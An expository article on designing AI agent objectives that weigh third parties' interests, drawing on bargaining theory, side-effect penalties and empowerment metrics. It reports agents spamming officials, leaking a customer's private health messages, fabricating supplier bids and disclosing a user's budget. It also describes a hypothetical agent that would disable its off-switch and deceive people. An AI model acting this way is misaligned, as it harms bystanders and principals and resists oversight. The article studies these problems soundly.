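# Building reciprocity and respect for others' interests into an AI agent's objective

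## What it means to build reciprocity and others' interests into an objective

An AI agent is a program that takes actions towards a goal on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Today it is usually a large language model with access to tools such as a browser and an email account. The agent's objective is whatever its developers train it to maximise or its principal instructs it to bring about, and it can be a numerical reward, a formula or a sentence in plain English. Usually the objective describes only what the principal wants. Economists, game theorists and machine-learning researchers have worked out several ways to change the objective so that the agent also takes some account of the people and programs it deals with.

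A recent experiment shows what can happen when an agent pursues a goal without reciprocity or respect for others' interests. An independent AI-safety specialist, publishing through the testing company Vals AI, gave six models the job of recovering £350 for a cancelled rail trip from London to Glasgow. The customer had missed the 28-day deadline for claims by a week. She told the agent to do everything possible and said she could not answer questions. The researchers intercepted the agents' mail and another model wrote the replies, so no real office was affected. According to a Russian news account, *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026), Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 days, 50 of them addressed to the office of one British member of parliament. Claude Opus 5.5 sent only eight messages. Claude Fable 5.1 found private messages about illness in the customer's mailbox,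 one of them from her mother, and passed the details to five organisations. The six agents sent the bank 152 messages in total, and none of them obtained a refund. Each model had only one run, and the test system prompted agents to carry on after they stopped, so the counts should not be read as a ranking.

The flood of email was consistent with the instruction, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one more email costs the sender nothing and raises the chance of a £350 refund by one in a thousand. The customer's expected gain is 35 pence, so an agent that maximises her money sends it. Suppose the email also takes up £2 of a caseworker's time. The objective leaves out that £2, effectively giving it a weight of zero. If the objective gave it the same weight as the customer's money, the agent would stop once the next email added less than about 0.6 percentage points to the chance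 of success (2 divided by 350). A language model does not actually run this calculation, but an instruction to do everything possible also leaves out the caseworker's time.

An objective can leave out more of others' interests when the goal is to run a whole business. Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a year to run vending machines, and scores it only on its final bank balance. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record there, with a mean balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports the record together with fabricated supplier bids, broken agreements with rival agents, and customer complaints that should have led to refunds but did not. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, however, the record comes from solo runs, while the trouble arose in a competitive version, where Opus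 5 finished second with about $7,000. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model calls it the company's most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit. Both results can be true, because much of that audit concerns whether a model misleads its users or helps them do harm, and suppliers and rival vendors are not its users.

Economists call a harm that falls on people outside a deal an externality, and the standard remedies are liability after the event and regulation before it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains why agents make both harder to apply. A clerk who misreads a vendor's page places one bad order, but an agent repeats the order until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. In the book's example, it places forty before anyone looks. Blame is then hard to apportion among the page, the retrieval software, the model, the person who gave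 the agent authority to buy, and the schedule for reviewing its work. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of users, agents and platforms, proves that user control strengthens the incentive to invest but generally leaves too little incentive to reduce risks to third parties, unless transfers, liability or certification supply it. Changing the agent's objective can address the problem within the agent itself, by giving weight to third parties' interests when it chooses what to do.

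The agent must still take its principal's side. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a rental negotiation in which GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints to the other party, and it proposes training against such disclosures. An agent can keep a client's budget secret without lying about a rival offer. Human lawyers do this as part of their job, and Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

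### Three demands that are easy to confuse

A call for a more considerate agent can mean that the agent should leave no one below their own baseline level of well-being. Game theorists call this individual rationality, though "mutual-benefit constraint" is a plainer name. It can also mean that the agent should share joint gains fairly, which is a stronger demand because a person can gain from a deal and still get a very small share. Or it can mean that the agent should practice reciprocity, treating others according to how they have acted or are likely to act, with kindness for kindness and some penalty for harm.

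An agent is negotiating for a second-hand bicycle that is worth £200 to the buyer, and the seller won't accept less than £100. The seller asks for £150 and volunteers that the rear wheel needs work. The agent falsely claims that a cheaper bicycle is for sale across town, refuses to compromise, and gets the price down to £101. The seller is £1 better off than with no sale, so the deal satisfies the mutual-benefit constraint. But the buyer gets £99 of the £100 total gain, and the agent lied to a seller who had been honest about the wheel.

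An agent can also meet one of these demands while failing another. If the seller posts a false review of the buyer and the agent posts one back, the agent has reciprocated, but both sides are worse off than if they had never met. Or suppose the buyer and seller are civil to each other and agree on £150, which splits their gains equally, but the seller had already promised the bicycle to a neighbour, who has since turned down another one. The neighbour loses out as an outsider, someone whom a deal affects without being a party to it. A developer who writes "be fair" into an agent's instructions has not specified which of these outcomes to avoid, or which demand takes priority when they conflict.

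### Rewards, games and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two fields supply most of the vocabulary, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, argues that they describe the same object from two sides. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a reward, a number, and it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions in each situation. The usual objective is the expected value of

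r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ at the second, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In game theory a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a utility: a number that stands for how good an outcome is for that player. Each player's payoff depends on what everyone does, but in the standard model each player maximises only its own.

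The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known example of where that can lead. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore better for each player whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Situations in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose when all do so are called social dilemmas. Taking turns at exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, since 5 in one round and 0 in the next averages 2.5 per round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

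Simple generosity fails here too, because a player who always cooperates gets 0 against a defector instead of the 1 it could have secured by defecting. If the two players meet repeatedly, however, each can make its cooperation depend on how the other has acted before. Formal models of reciprocity are built on this kind of conditional cooperation.

Engineers often apply single-agent learning methods to such games by treating the other player as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán notes that this is correct when the other player's policy is frozen, but not when all the players are learning at once. A counterpart who learns will change its later behavior in response to what the agent does now. An agent whose designers ignore this can look well-behaved against a fixed partner but teach one that learns to defect.

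### One machine, two users

The Prisoner's Dilemma has only four outcomes, too few to show the difference between a tolerable division and a fair one. Dividing 100 hours on a computing cluster between two parties, A and B, allows more outcomes. A is the agent's principal and gains 1 point of utility from every hour. B is the counterpart in the deal and gains 2 points an hour for up to 70 hours and nothing after that. If A gets *a* hours and B gets *b*, A's utility is *a* and B's is the smaller of 2*b* and 140.

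The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that some division of the hours can produce. Some of these pairs are wasteful. Giving 20 hours to A and 80 to B produces (20, 140), and moving ten hours from B to A would raise A's utility to 30 without lowering B's. When no such improvement remains, the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, where neither party can gain without the other losing. Here the frontier is the straight line from (100, 0) to (30, 140). For each hour A gives up along this line, A loses 1 point and B gains 2.

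What counts as a gain depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Game theorists call that outcome the disagreement point, and it serves as the baseline in bargaining theory. The example has two versions:

- In version one, nothing runs without an agreement. The disagreement point is (0, 0).
- In version two, A runs 40 hours and B runs 20 without any agreement, and 40 hours stand idle. The disagreement point is (40, 40).

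A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The surplus is what the parties gain together over the disagreement point.

| Hours to A / to B | Utilities (A, B) | Gains in version one | Gains in version two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | (100, 0) | +100, 0 | +60, −40 |
| 80 / 20 | (80, 40) | +80, +40 | +40, 0 |
| 50 / 50 | (50, 100) | +50, +100 | +10, +60 |
| 40 / 60 | (40, 120) | +40, +120 | 0, +80 |
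| 30 / 70 | (30, 140) | +30, +140 | −10, +100 |

In version one the mutual-benefit constraint hardly binds. An agent that cares only for A could propose 99.5 hours for A and half an hour for B, and B would still be 1 point better off than with nothing. In version two the constraint has teeth. On the frontier it rules out everything except the stretch from (80, 40) to (40, 120), and it rules out (30, 140), the division with the largest total, because A would lose 10 points by agreeing to it. So an agent that adds up everyone's points and maximises the sum will, in version two, make its own principal worse off than no deal at all. (Adding the points up also assumes that one of A's is worth the same as one of B's, and nothing so far justifies that.)

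The constraint still allows a wide range of outcomes. At (80, 40), A takes the whole surplus of 40 points, and at (40, 120), B takes the whole surplus of 80. Neither party falls below its baseline in either case, but few people would call either outcome fair.

### Older versions of the idea

The golden rule, "do unto others as you would have them do unto you", partly overlaps with the idea of reciprocity and respect for others' interests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* traces it through Jewish and Christian scripture and through Confucius, who made it a centrepiece of his ethics, and distinguishes it from its negative "silver" form: do nothing to others that you would not have done to you. The silver form is close to the demand to leave others no worse off, while the golden form also calls for treating them fairly and even helping them. According to the article,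 neither form obliges anyone to put up with exploitation, which is a matter for separate precepts such as turning the other cheek. The article also argues that the rule suits small groups, where people notice who takes more than they give and can put some pressure on them. An agent that writes to hundreds of strangers works in a very different setting. The rule's wording is also a familiar problem, because what A would like done to A may be no guide to what B wants.

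Social-contract theorists ask "what could we agree to?" instead of "how would I like it?", but they disagree about why agreement matters. For David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), it matters because it is mutually advantageous. Rational people accept limits on the pursuit of their own interests because each of them does better when all accept such limits, and they owe this restraint to those who are disposed to return it. This view is close to bargaining theory, and it has the uncomfortable consequence that someone with nothing to offer has little claim on anybody. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), starts from justifiability to each person. An act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and a person can have good reason to reject a principle without having any bargaining power. Several contractualist proposals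 for AI follow Scanlon's approach. In version two of the machine example, a follower of Gauthier would begin from the 40 points each party can get alone and ask whether either got there by making the other worse off. A follower of Scanlon would also ask what the hours would be used for.

A designer building this into an agent has to settle whose interests count and what a point measures before setting a baseline, and has to set the baseline before there is a surplus to divide. The designer then chooses a bargaining solution, a rule that picks one outcome from the feasible set given the disagreement point, and writes it into the objective as a formula, a constraint or an instruction. Before training and testing the agent, the designer also has to decide how it should respond to others' behavior, including that of counterparts who make threats or hold a different idea of fairness. Parties who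 are weak, cannot reciprocate or are absent from the bargaining need separate attention, since a rule for sharing gains among those who bargain may give them nothing.

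## Choosing whose interests count and how to measure them

An agent that chases a rail refund affects more people than the customer and the bank. Caseworkers lose time reading its messages, and constituents wait longer when their letters sit behind 50 emails in an MP's office. The customer's mother lost some privacy when an agent passed on her message about an illness. A designer has to decide which of these people the objective should cover, and that decision can change which outcome counts as fair.

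The machine-time example shows how much the choice of whose interests count can matter. An agent that maximises the total gives A 30 hours and B 70, since B gains 2 points an hour and A gains 1. Suppose B's jobs make the cooling fans so loud that a neighbour, C, loses sleep worth 1.5 points for each hour of noise. If the agent also counts C's interests, an hour for B adds only half a point to the total, so the agent gives all 100 hours to A, even though A's and B's preferences haven't changed.

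Each party's share also depends on how the designer counts the parties. An equal split of 100 hours gives A and B 50 hours each. But if B is a laboratory with two teams and the designer counts each team separately, A gets a third of the hours and B gets two thirds. A company could exploit this rule to get a larger share by dividing itself on paper.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured what happens to a person the objective leaves out. They built simulated five-by-five grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes out of the user's way. They trained some assistants to infer the user's goal and help with it, and others to maximise the user's "empowerment", which is roughly how much a person's own actions determine what happens next (formally, the mutual information between those actions and the state of the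 world three steps later). They then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts, out of 100 in each row, in which the bystander had less empowerment than under the random assistant.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
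| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, it left the bystander stuck in a corner because the user never had a reason to go there. The researchers suspect that the 96% arose because the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, and freezing the bystander removed that noise.

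Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander to the objective with the same weight as the user. Across 106 layouts in which the user-only version had harmed the bystander, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% and showed no significant change in the rest, but the user collected less reward. Equal weights were a convenient choice, since, as they point out, there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. Their method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander is able to do, which is difficult for an agent that writes to strangers.

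### Preferences, welfare or ability

The designer also has to choose what to measure for each person on the list. It could be how far people get what they want, how well their lives go, or how much they are able to do. These measures often favor the same action, but they can conflict. Suppose a man with a gambling problem tells his banking agent to move his savings to a betting account. An agent that satisfies preferences makes the transfer. An agent that promotes his welfare might refuse, but it then needs a view of what is good for him, which he may not share. An agent that protects his abilities would consider what he could still do after the transfer, and would probably hesitate to empty the account.

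Another weakness of preferences, which the economist Amartya Sen emphasised, is that people who have had little for a long time often learn to want little. An agent that aims only to satisfy their preferences will therefore give them little. Sen's alternative, the capability approach, measures how people are doing by what they are able to do and be.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective built on ability. By power they mean the ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, where a goal is any set of states that a person might want to bring about. For each goal *g*, the agent estimates V(*g*), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried. The estimate allows for habits, mistakes and wrong beliefs about what other people will do. The agent then squares the probabilities and adds them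 up:

X = Σ V(*g*)²

The person's power is log₂ X, measured in bits. Someone who can choose with certainty between two goals has X = 2, which gives 1 bit of power. Someone with four goals, each of which they would reach half the time, has X = 4 × (½)² = 1, which gives 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to options that people can rely on.

To calculate its reward at each moment, the agent adds up 1/X for each person, raises the sum to an exponent slightly above 1 and makes the result negative. The exponent, 1.1 in the experiment, is meant to discourage large swings over time. Taking reciprocals gives most weight to the people with least power. If two people have 1 bit each, the reciprocals sum to ½ + ½ = 1. If the agent takes away one person's last choice, that person's term alone becomes 1, so no gain to the other person can make up for the loss.

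This protection weakens as the number of beneficiaries grows. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one of them drops to a single option while the other two rise to eight options each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which the agent counts as an improvement. A successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives similar formulas from axioms and gives the general condition. If the designer raises each reciprocal to the power ξ, the agent will not take a person's last bit to benefit others who start with 1 bit each, provided there are at most 2^ξ − 1 of them. Protecting one person against a million others would require a ξ of about 20, while the 2025 paper uses 1.

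The agent adds up its rewards over time, discounting later ones, and maximises the total "softly", meaning that it chooses at random, with better actions more likely, instead of always taking the one with the highest score. The measure surely omits something that matters about power, and an agent that pushed the score as high as possible might seriously damage whatever it omits.

The small experiment took place in a gridworld, where a locked door stood between one simulated human and a green square. The agent did not know that the human wanted to reach the square, and its designers counted every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the agent learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This showed that an agent can be useful without guessing what someone wants. Because the experiment included only one human, it could not test how the agent divides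 power among people, and the 2026 paper leaves empirical validation to later work.

Heitzig and Potham also work out how such an agent would behave in other situations. It would keep menus short enough for people to choose well, and it would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order. It would probably let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them coordinate worse. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call these last effects undesirable, because they occur only when measured human power goes up. They suggest a penalty to discourage the deception, and anyone who thinks deceiving people is disrespectful in itself will want something like it.

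### Finding out what people want

An agent can try to infer people's preferences from their behavior. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain a person's observed choices, but usually many would. A woman who takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise, dislike lifts or believe that the lift is broken. "Assistance games" improve on this by keeping the agent uncertain about the person's utility function and letting the person, who knows the agent is uncertain, teach it. They still assume that there is a true utility function to find. Heitzig and Potham doubt this assumption because people's goals change and the same behavior fits different goals.

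A language model can easily ask people what they want, but people don't always know, and they have a reason to lie when their answer affects how much they get. An agent also can't ask people it doesn't know about, or those who cannot speak for themselves.

The human-power measure avoids both problems by covering all the goals a person might have, but its result depends on how the designer lists those goals. Someone who can reliably reach any of four places, one of them a library, has 2 bits of power. If the designer lists the library's eight rooms instead of the library, the person has eleven goals and about 3.5 bits, though nothing in their life has changed. Heitzig and Potham warn that developers might end up with "convenient" goal sets that make an agent look more helpful than it is. They also suggest a middle way, in which the agent starts with a probability for each possible goal and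 updates it as it watches the person. If the agent learned quickly, it would be more like an ordinary assistant, and the problem of the woman on the stairs would return.

### Points without a common unit

An agent that knew each person's preferences perfectly would still not know how to compare them between people. Economists usually infer utility from choices, including choices between gambles. If B is indifferent between 35 hours for certain and a coin toss between 70 hours and none, then the utility of 35 hours is halfway between the utilities of 70 hours and none. But multiplying all of B's utilities by ten would not change any prediction about B's choices. A's and B's behavior therefore cannot establish the machine-time example's assumption that an hour is worth twice as much to B as to A.

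Measuring people's interests in a common unit requires a further assumption, and the usual choices all have drawbacks. An agent could count everyone's pounds equally, but this favours the rich, who can pay more for the same relief. It could score each person's worst outcome as 0 and best as 1, but this gives a mild wish the same weight as a desperate need. Heitzig and Potham's probabilities also run from 0 to 1, which stops a "utility monster", a being with boundless utility, from taking everything. However, a 50% chance of reaching a hospital gets the same score as a 50% chance of reaching a cinema. Some bargaining rules give the same answer whatever units the parties use, so they don't require comparing interests between people.

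Since nobody can check the units, people can exaggerate. Suppose the agent asks A and B how many points they gain per hour and maximises the sum of the reported points. If A reports 1, B gets nothing by reporting 0.9 but 70 hours by reporting 1.1. B would gain by reporting 1.1 even if an hour were really worth only half as much to B as to A, and A would then gain by reporting 1.2.

Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 stops this bidding war but can start another, in which each side gains by pretending to want less. Suppose A's best outcome is 100 hours, so each hour is worth 1/100 to A, while B's best is 70 hours, so each is worth 1/70 to B. B gets 70 hours and A gets 30. If A instead claims to have no use for more than 69 hours, each of those hours counts for 1/69, slightly more than B's 1/70. A then gets all 69, more than double its original share.

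Parties can also misreport in other ways. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, notes that a party may overstate what it could get without a deal, to win a higher priority, or misstate its beliefs so that the agent's decisions seem to affect it more.

John Nash's bargaining rule picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains. Changing units does not affect the rule, so B cannot benefit from multiplying every utility it reports by ten, but it can still lie about the shape of its preferences. The classic result on this problem is in Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian's *Distortion of Preferences and the Nash Theory of Bargaining* (1979). They considered two people dividing a single good, each of whom may report any utility function with constant or diminishing returns, and proved that each does best to claim constant returns, whatever the other reports.

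Suppose A and B must divide 100 hours, and each could use all of them. A's true utility is the square root of its hours, so each extra hour adds less than the last, while B's utility is its number of hours. If both report honestly, Nash's rule maximises √*a* × (100 − *a*), where *a* is A's hours, and gives A 33⅓ hours. If A claims that every hour is worth the same, the rule maximises *a* × (100 − *a*) and A gets 50. When everyone reports strategically, the result is always an equal split, so the designer gains nothing by asking for their utilities.

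### Principals who disagree about the facts

Sometimes two principals share an agent, such as when a couple has a domestic robot or two companies have a joint security system. They may have different goals and different beliefs about what will happen. If their beliefs are the same, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that an agent is Pareto-optimal when it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights.

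Critch proved that fixed weights are not enough when beliefs differ. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with an example about cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will give a cake to one of them or cut it in half. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

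A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this policy. If the weights are fairly even it cuts the cake whatever the colour, and if they are lopsided it always favours the same person. According to the theorem, a Pareto-optimal agent has to judge each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs, and its weights have to change as it learns:

new weight of principal *j* ∝ *w*ⱼ × Pⱼ(what the agent has observed)

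Here *w*ⱼ is the starting weight and Pⱼ is the probability that principal *j* assigned to those observations, given the agent's actions. The weights depend on the observations because each principal uses their own beliefs to judge a policy before anything has happened. The red-cake case counts for 90% of Alice's expected utility calculation and 10% of Bob's. So when the robot plans what to do with a red cake, it multiplies Alice's utility by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1.

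With equal starting weights, if the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. When the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores 20. If a second event turns out as Alice expected, and their forecasts were again 90% and 10%, the ratio becomes 81 to 1.

Bob might understandably regret this. He agreed to the policy because he was confident, but he was wrong, and now he has no cake and a robot that pays him little attention. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract works only if the principals remain willing to uphold it after its implicit bets are settled. The bet may also have been a bad idea from the start. For Alice to do better than half a cake on average, the chance of red must be above two thirds, and for Bob to do better it must be below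 one third, so no single forecast makes the bet good for both. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs "spurious unanimity" and did not think it should carry the usual moral weight.

The weights also shift regardless of need. Someone with poor information can lose influence over an agent that makes decisions about their life. The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but often one has seen something the other hasn't. Critch suggests that one might then give up some control over the agent in return for the other's information.

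The theorem does not determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a policy of maximising Alice's utility and ignoring Bob is also Pareto-optimal, even if Bob would be better off leaving and buying his own robot.

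## Setting the baseline below which no one may be pushed

Weights like those in Alice and Bob's robot determine how much each person counts, but they let an agent make one person worse off whenever someone else gains enough. To prevent that, a designer can give each person a baseline. If *u* is how well off a person ends up and *b* is their baseline, then

harm = max(0, *b* − *u*)

Someone who ends up 5 points below their baseline has suffered 5 points of harm, while someone who ends up 5 points above it has suffered none. The formula never goes negative, so one person's gain can't cancel another's loss. The agent can either rule out every action that causes harm or subtract the harm from its reward at some rate. Holding a learning algorithm to a strict limit requires specialized methods. Either way, the result depends on *b*.

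### Four baselines for one loading bay

Suppose a delivery firm's agent books hours in a loading bay that the firm shares with a florist. Last week the florist had the bay for 10 hours. Roadworks start this week, and she will get 6 hours if the agent makes no new bookings. The agent has standing bookings, and she would get 8 hours if the firm had never installed it. Her lease entitles her to 12. The agent now proposes a timetable that gives her 7.

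| Baseline | Florist's hours | Harm from a timetable of 7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 10 | 3 hours |
| The agent does nothing from now on | 6 | None |
| The agent does not exist | 8 | 1 hour |
| What she is entitled to | 12 | 5 hours |

The starting state is easy to observe, but using it as the baseline holds the agent responsible for the effects of the roadworks. Comparing with inaction excludes those effects but accepts the agent's standing bookings, however it got them. Comparing with a world without the agent requires estimating what the florist would have done. A baseline of entitlements depends on leases, laws and customs, which an agent can't work out by watching the bay.

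"Doing nothing" can also be hard to define. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, note that earlier work equated it with switching the agent off, which is hard to express as a course of action in many settings. An agent steering a car along a motorway, for example, cannot safely do nothing, and if its baseline is a crash, almost anything it does counts as an improvement.

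Researchers sometimes choose a baseline that looks neutral but isn't. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the assistant left a bystander boxed into a corner. This caused no harm compared with doing nothing, but the assistant scored badly because it was compared with one that moved boxes at random, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident. The random baseline therefore in effect required the assistant to help.

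### Putting other people's losses into the reward

An early formal attempt to make a learning agent take account of such losses came from Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*. In their basic set-up, one agent learns a task and finishes it, and others then act in the world it leaves behind. The agent needn't know who the others are. It has a list of possible value functions, each with a probability P(V), where V(s) is the total future reward that somebody could expect from state s. When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives

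α₁ × (its own reward) + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Before that, it receives only α₁ times its own reward at each step. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". An agent with α₂ = 0 ignores everyone else, and one with α₁ = 0 ignores its own task.

This version pays the agent for helping people as well as for leaving them unharmed. A worst-case variant replaces the sum with the lowest V(s′) on the list, to guard against rare disasters. The variant closest to a baseline replaces the sum with

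Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀))

where s₀ is the starting state. If a possible person's prospects fall from 10 to 6, the agent gets credit for only 6. If they rise from 10 to 15, it still gets credit for 10.

The researchers illustrated the difference with a grid that several agents enter from different places, all wanting to play with the same doll. Under the basic formula, the acting agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case formula, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. Under the no-negative-change formula, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would make one of the others worse off.

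The main experiments used Craft-World, a grid in which agents build boxes. To make a box, an agent needs wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. In one experiment, a trained agent worked alongside a second agent that followed a fixed routine. There was a one-point penalty for each step, and the second agent lost a further 100 points if it could never finish. The table shows what the trained agent learned to do with α₁ = 1.

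| Weight on the worker (α₂) | What the trained agent does | Its reward | Worker's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the worker use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. The agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the worker 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. The agent loses 8 points by waiting for the worker to finish and saves the worker 8, so waiting is worthwhile only when α₂ exceeds 1. Even a very small weight prevented most of the damage. In another experiment, where the workers came one after the other, an agent trained with a large α₂ gave up 12 points to carry extra wood to the factory, although the next worker could have fetched it and lost no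 more than that.

These numbers show the effect of the weights, but neither experiment used the no-negative-change formula. The evidence for that formula is the doll.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also warn that an agent with this reward might still cause harm and do just enough good to offset it. It could break a man's window and mow his lawn, leaving his total prospects unchanged. The agent can also avoid a penalty for harming one person if a single value function covers a group. Suppose C and D each start with 10 points, and the agent's plan leaves C with 4 and D with 20. If C and D have separate value functions, each with probability ½, the agent's credit falls from 10 to ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7. If a single value function covers their combined welfare, that welfare rises from 20 to 24 and the agent loses no credit. Even separate functions don't guarantee C's protection, since the agent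 will go ahead if it gains more from its own task than α₂ times the lost credit.

The agent may also have an incentive never to finish, because its effect on others counts toward its reward only when it does. The researchers prove that this can't happen if future rewards count as much as immediate ones, the agent loses some reward at every step, and it has some way to finish. They leave open where a realistic list of value functions would come from.

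More recent work has tested a penalty for harm on language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents whose favours for one team can damage an absent team's work. Among what the paper calls trap favours, a penalty reduced the share that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less. The researchers also gave agents automatic reports of downstream errors caused by their earlier edits. In one version, the report identified exactly which code had broken another team's tests. The results suggest that agents with this feedback can keep granting favours while carrying them out more safely.

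### When protecting options becomes interference

In another of the 2021 illustrations, one agent has a garden on the shortest route to an exit and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. With a weight of 1 on the gardener, the trained agent goes around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which protects the gardener but forces a third agent to take the long way too. The formula does not account for whether the third agent had a right of way.

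A starting-state baseline can create the same incentive without any large weights. Suppose one value function on the agent's list belongs to a café owner, and a rival is about to open across the road. Her prospects will fall below V(s₀) unless the agent stops the rival, so the objective rewards the agent for stopping it.

Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and define it as departing from the default course of action for any purpose other than the task. They came to it through a different way of avoiding damage, which was to give the agent extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later, rather than list everything it shouldn't break. Each possible future task is to reach some state of the world, and its value is γⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps needed to get there. If the agent breaks a vase, the value of every future task that requires an intact vase drops to zero.

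An agent that earns reward for keeping its options open can interfere when other people use things up. In the sushi restaurant example, a dish travels along a conveyor belt and a diner eats it when it reaches the end. The agent can't do anything with the dish after that, so it takes the dish off the belt before the diner can eat it.

The remedy adds an imaginary reference agent that starts in the same place and follows the baseline policy, such as standing still. The real agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that both agents could complete it. If they need *n* and *n*′ steps, the value of the task is

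γ^max(*n*, *n*′) = min(γⁿ, γⁿ′)

With γ = 0.9, a dish two steps away is worth 0.81 to an agent that has kept the diner from eating it. But in the reference world the diner has eaten it, so its value there is 0 and the agent gains nothing by taking it. A vase that would have stayed intact is worth 0.81 in the reference world, so an agent that breaks it loses that credit. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without chance events, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline policy.

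The researchers compared the method with rewarding the agent for being able to return to the starting state. The table shows how often per run an agent interfered with the sushi or caused damage in three other grids.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box pushed into a corner | Boxes stuck in a coin-collecting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
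| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward for reversibility failed in the last two grids because the task required an irreversible step. Once that reward was lost, the agent had no reason to avoid further damage. These results came from exact calculations, which ran out of memory on a larger version of the coin game with three boxes. A neural network that approximated the values could handle the larger version but still left an average of 1.04 boxes stuck. In the restaurant, adding the baseline reduced the network's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per run.

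The method counts only what the agent could do later, so a robot with legs loses no options by blocking a wheelchair ramp. *Be Considerate* uses value functions that can belong to other people. One could put those functions into the min formula and compare their values with those in the reference world instead of the starting state. That would protect both the wheelchair user and the rival café. It would also give the agent no credit for stopping a thief who was about to take the diner's lunch, because the theft would happen by default. To treat the thief differently from the diner, the objective would have to specify who is entitled to the lunch.

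Chance makes the reference world harder to specify. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a visitor who knocks over a vase on 10% of days. The agent shouldn't stop the visitor on those days or break the vase itself on the others, so it has to know which kind of day it is. A simulator can replay the same day without the agent, but the researchers don't know how to do this in the real world.

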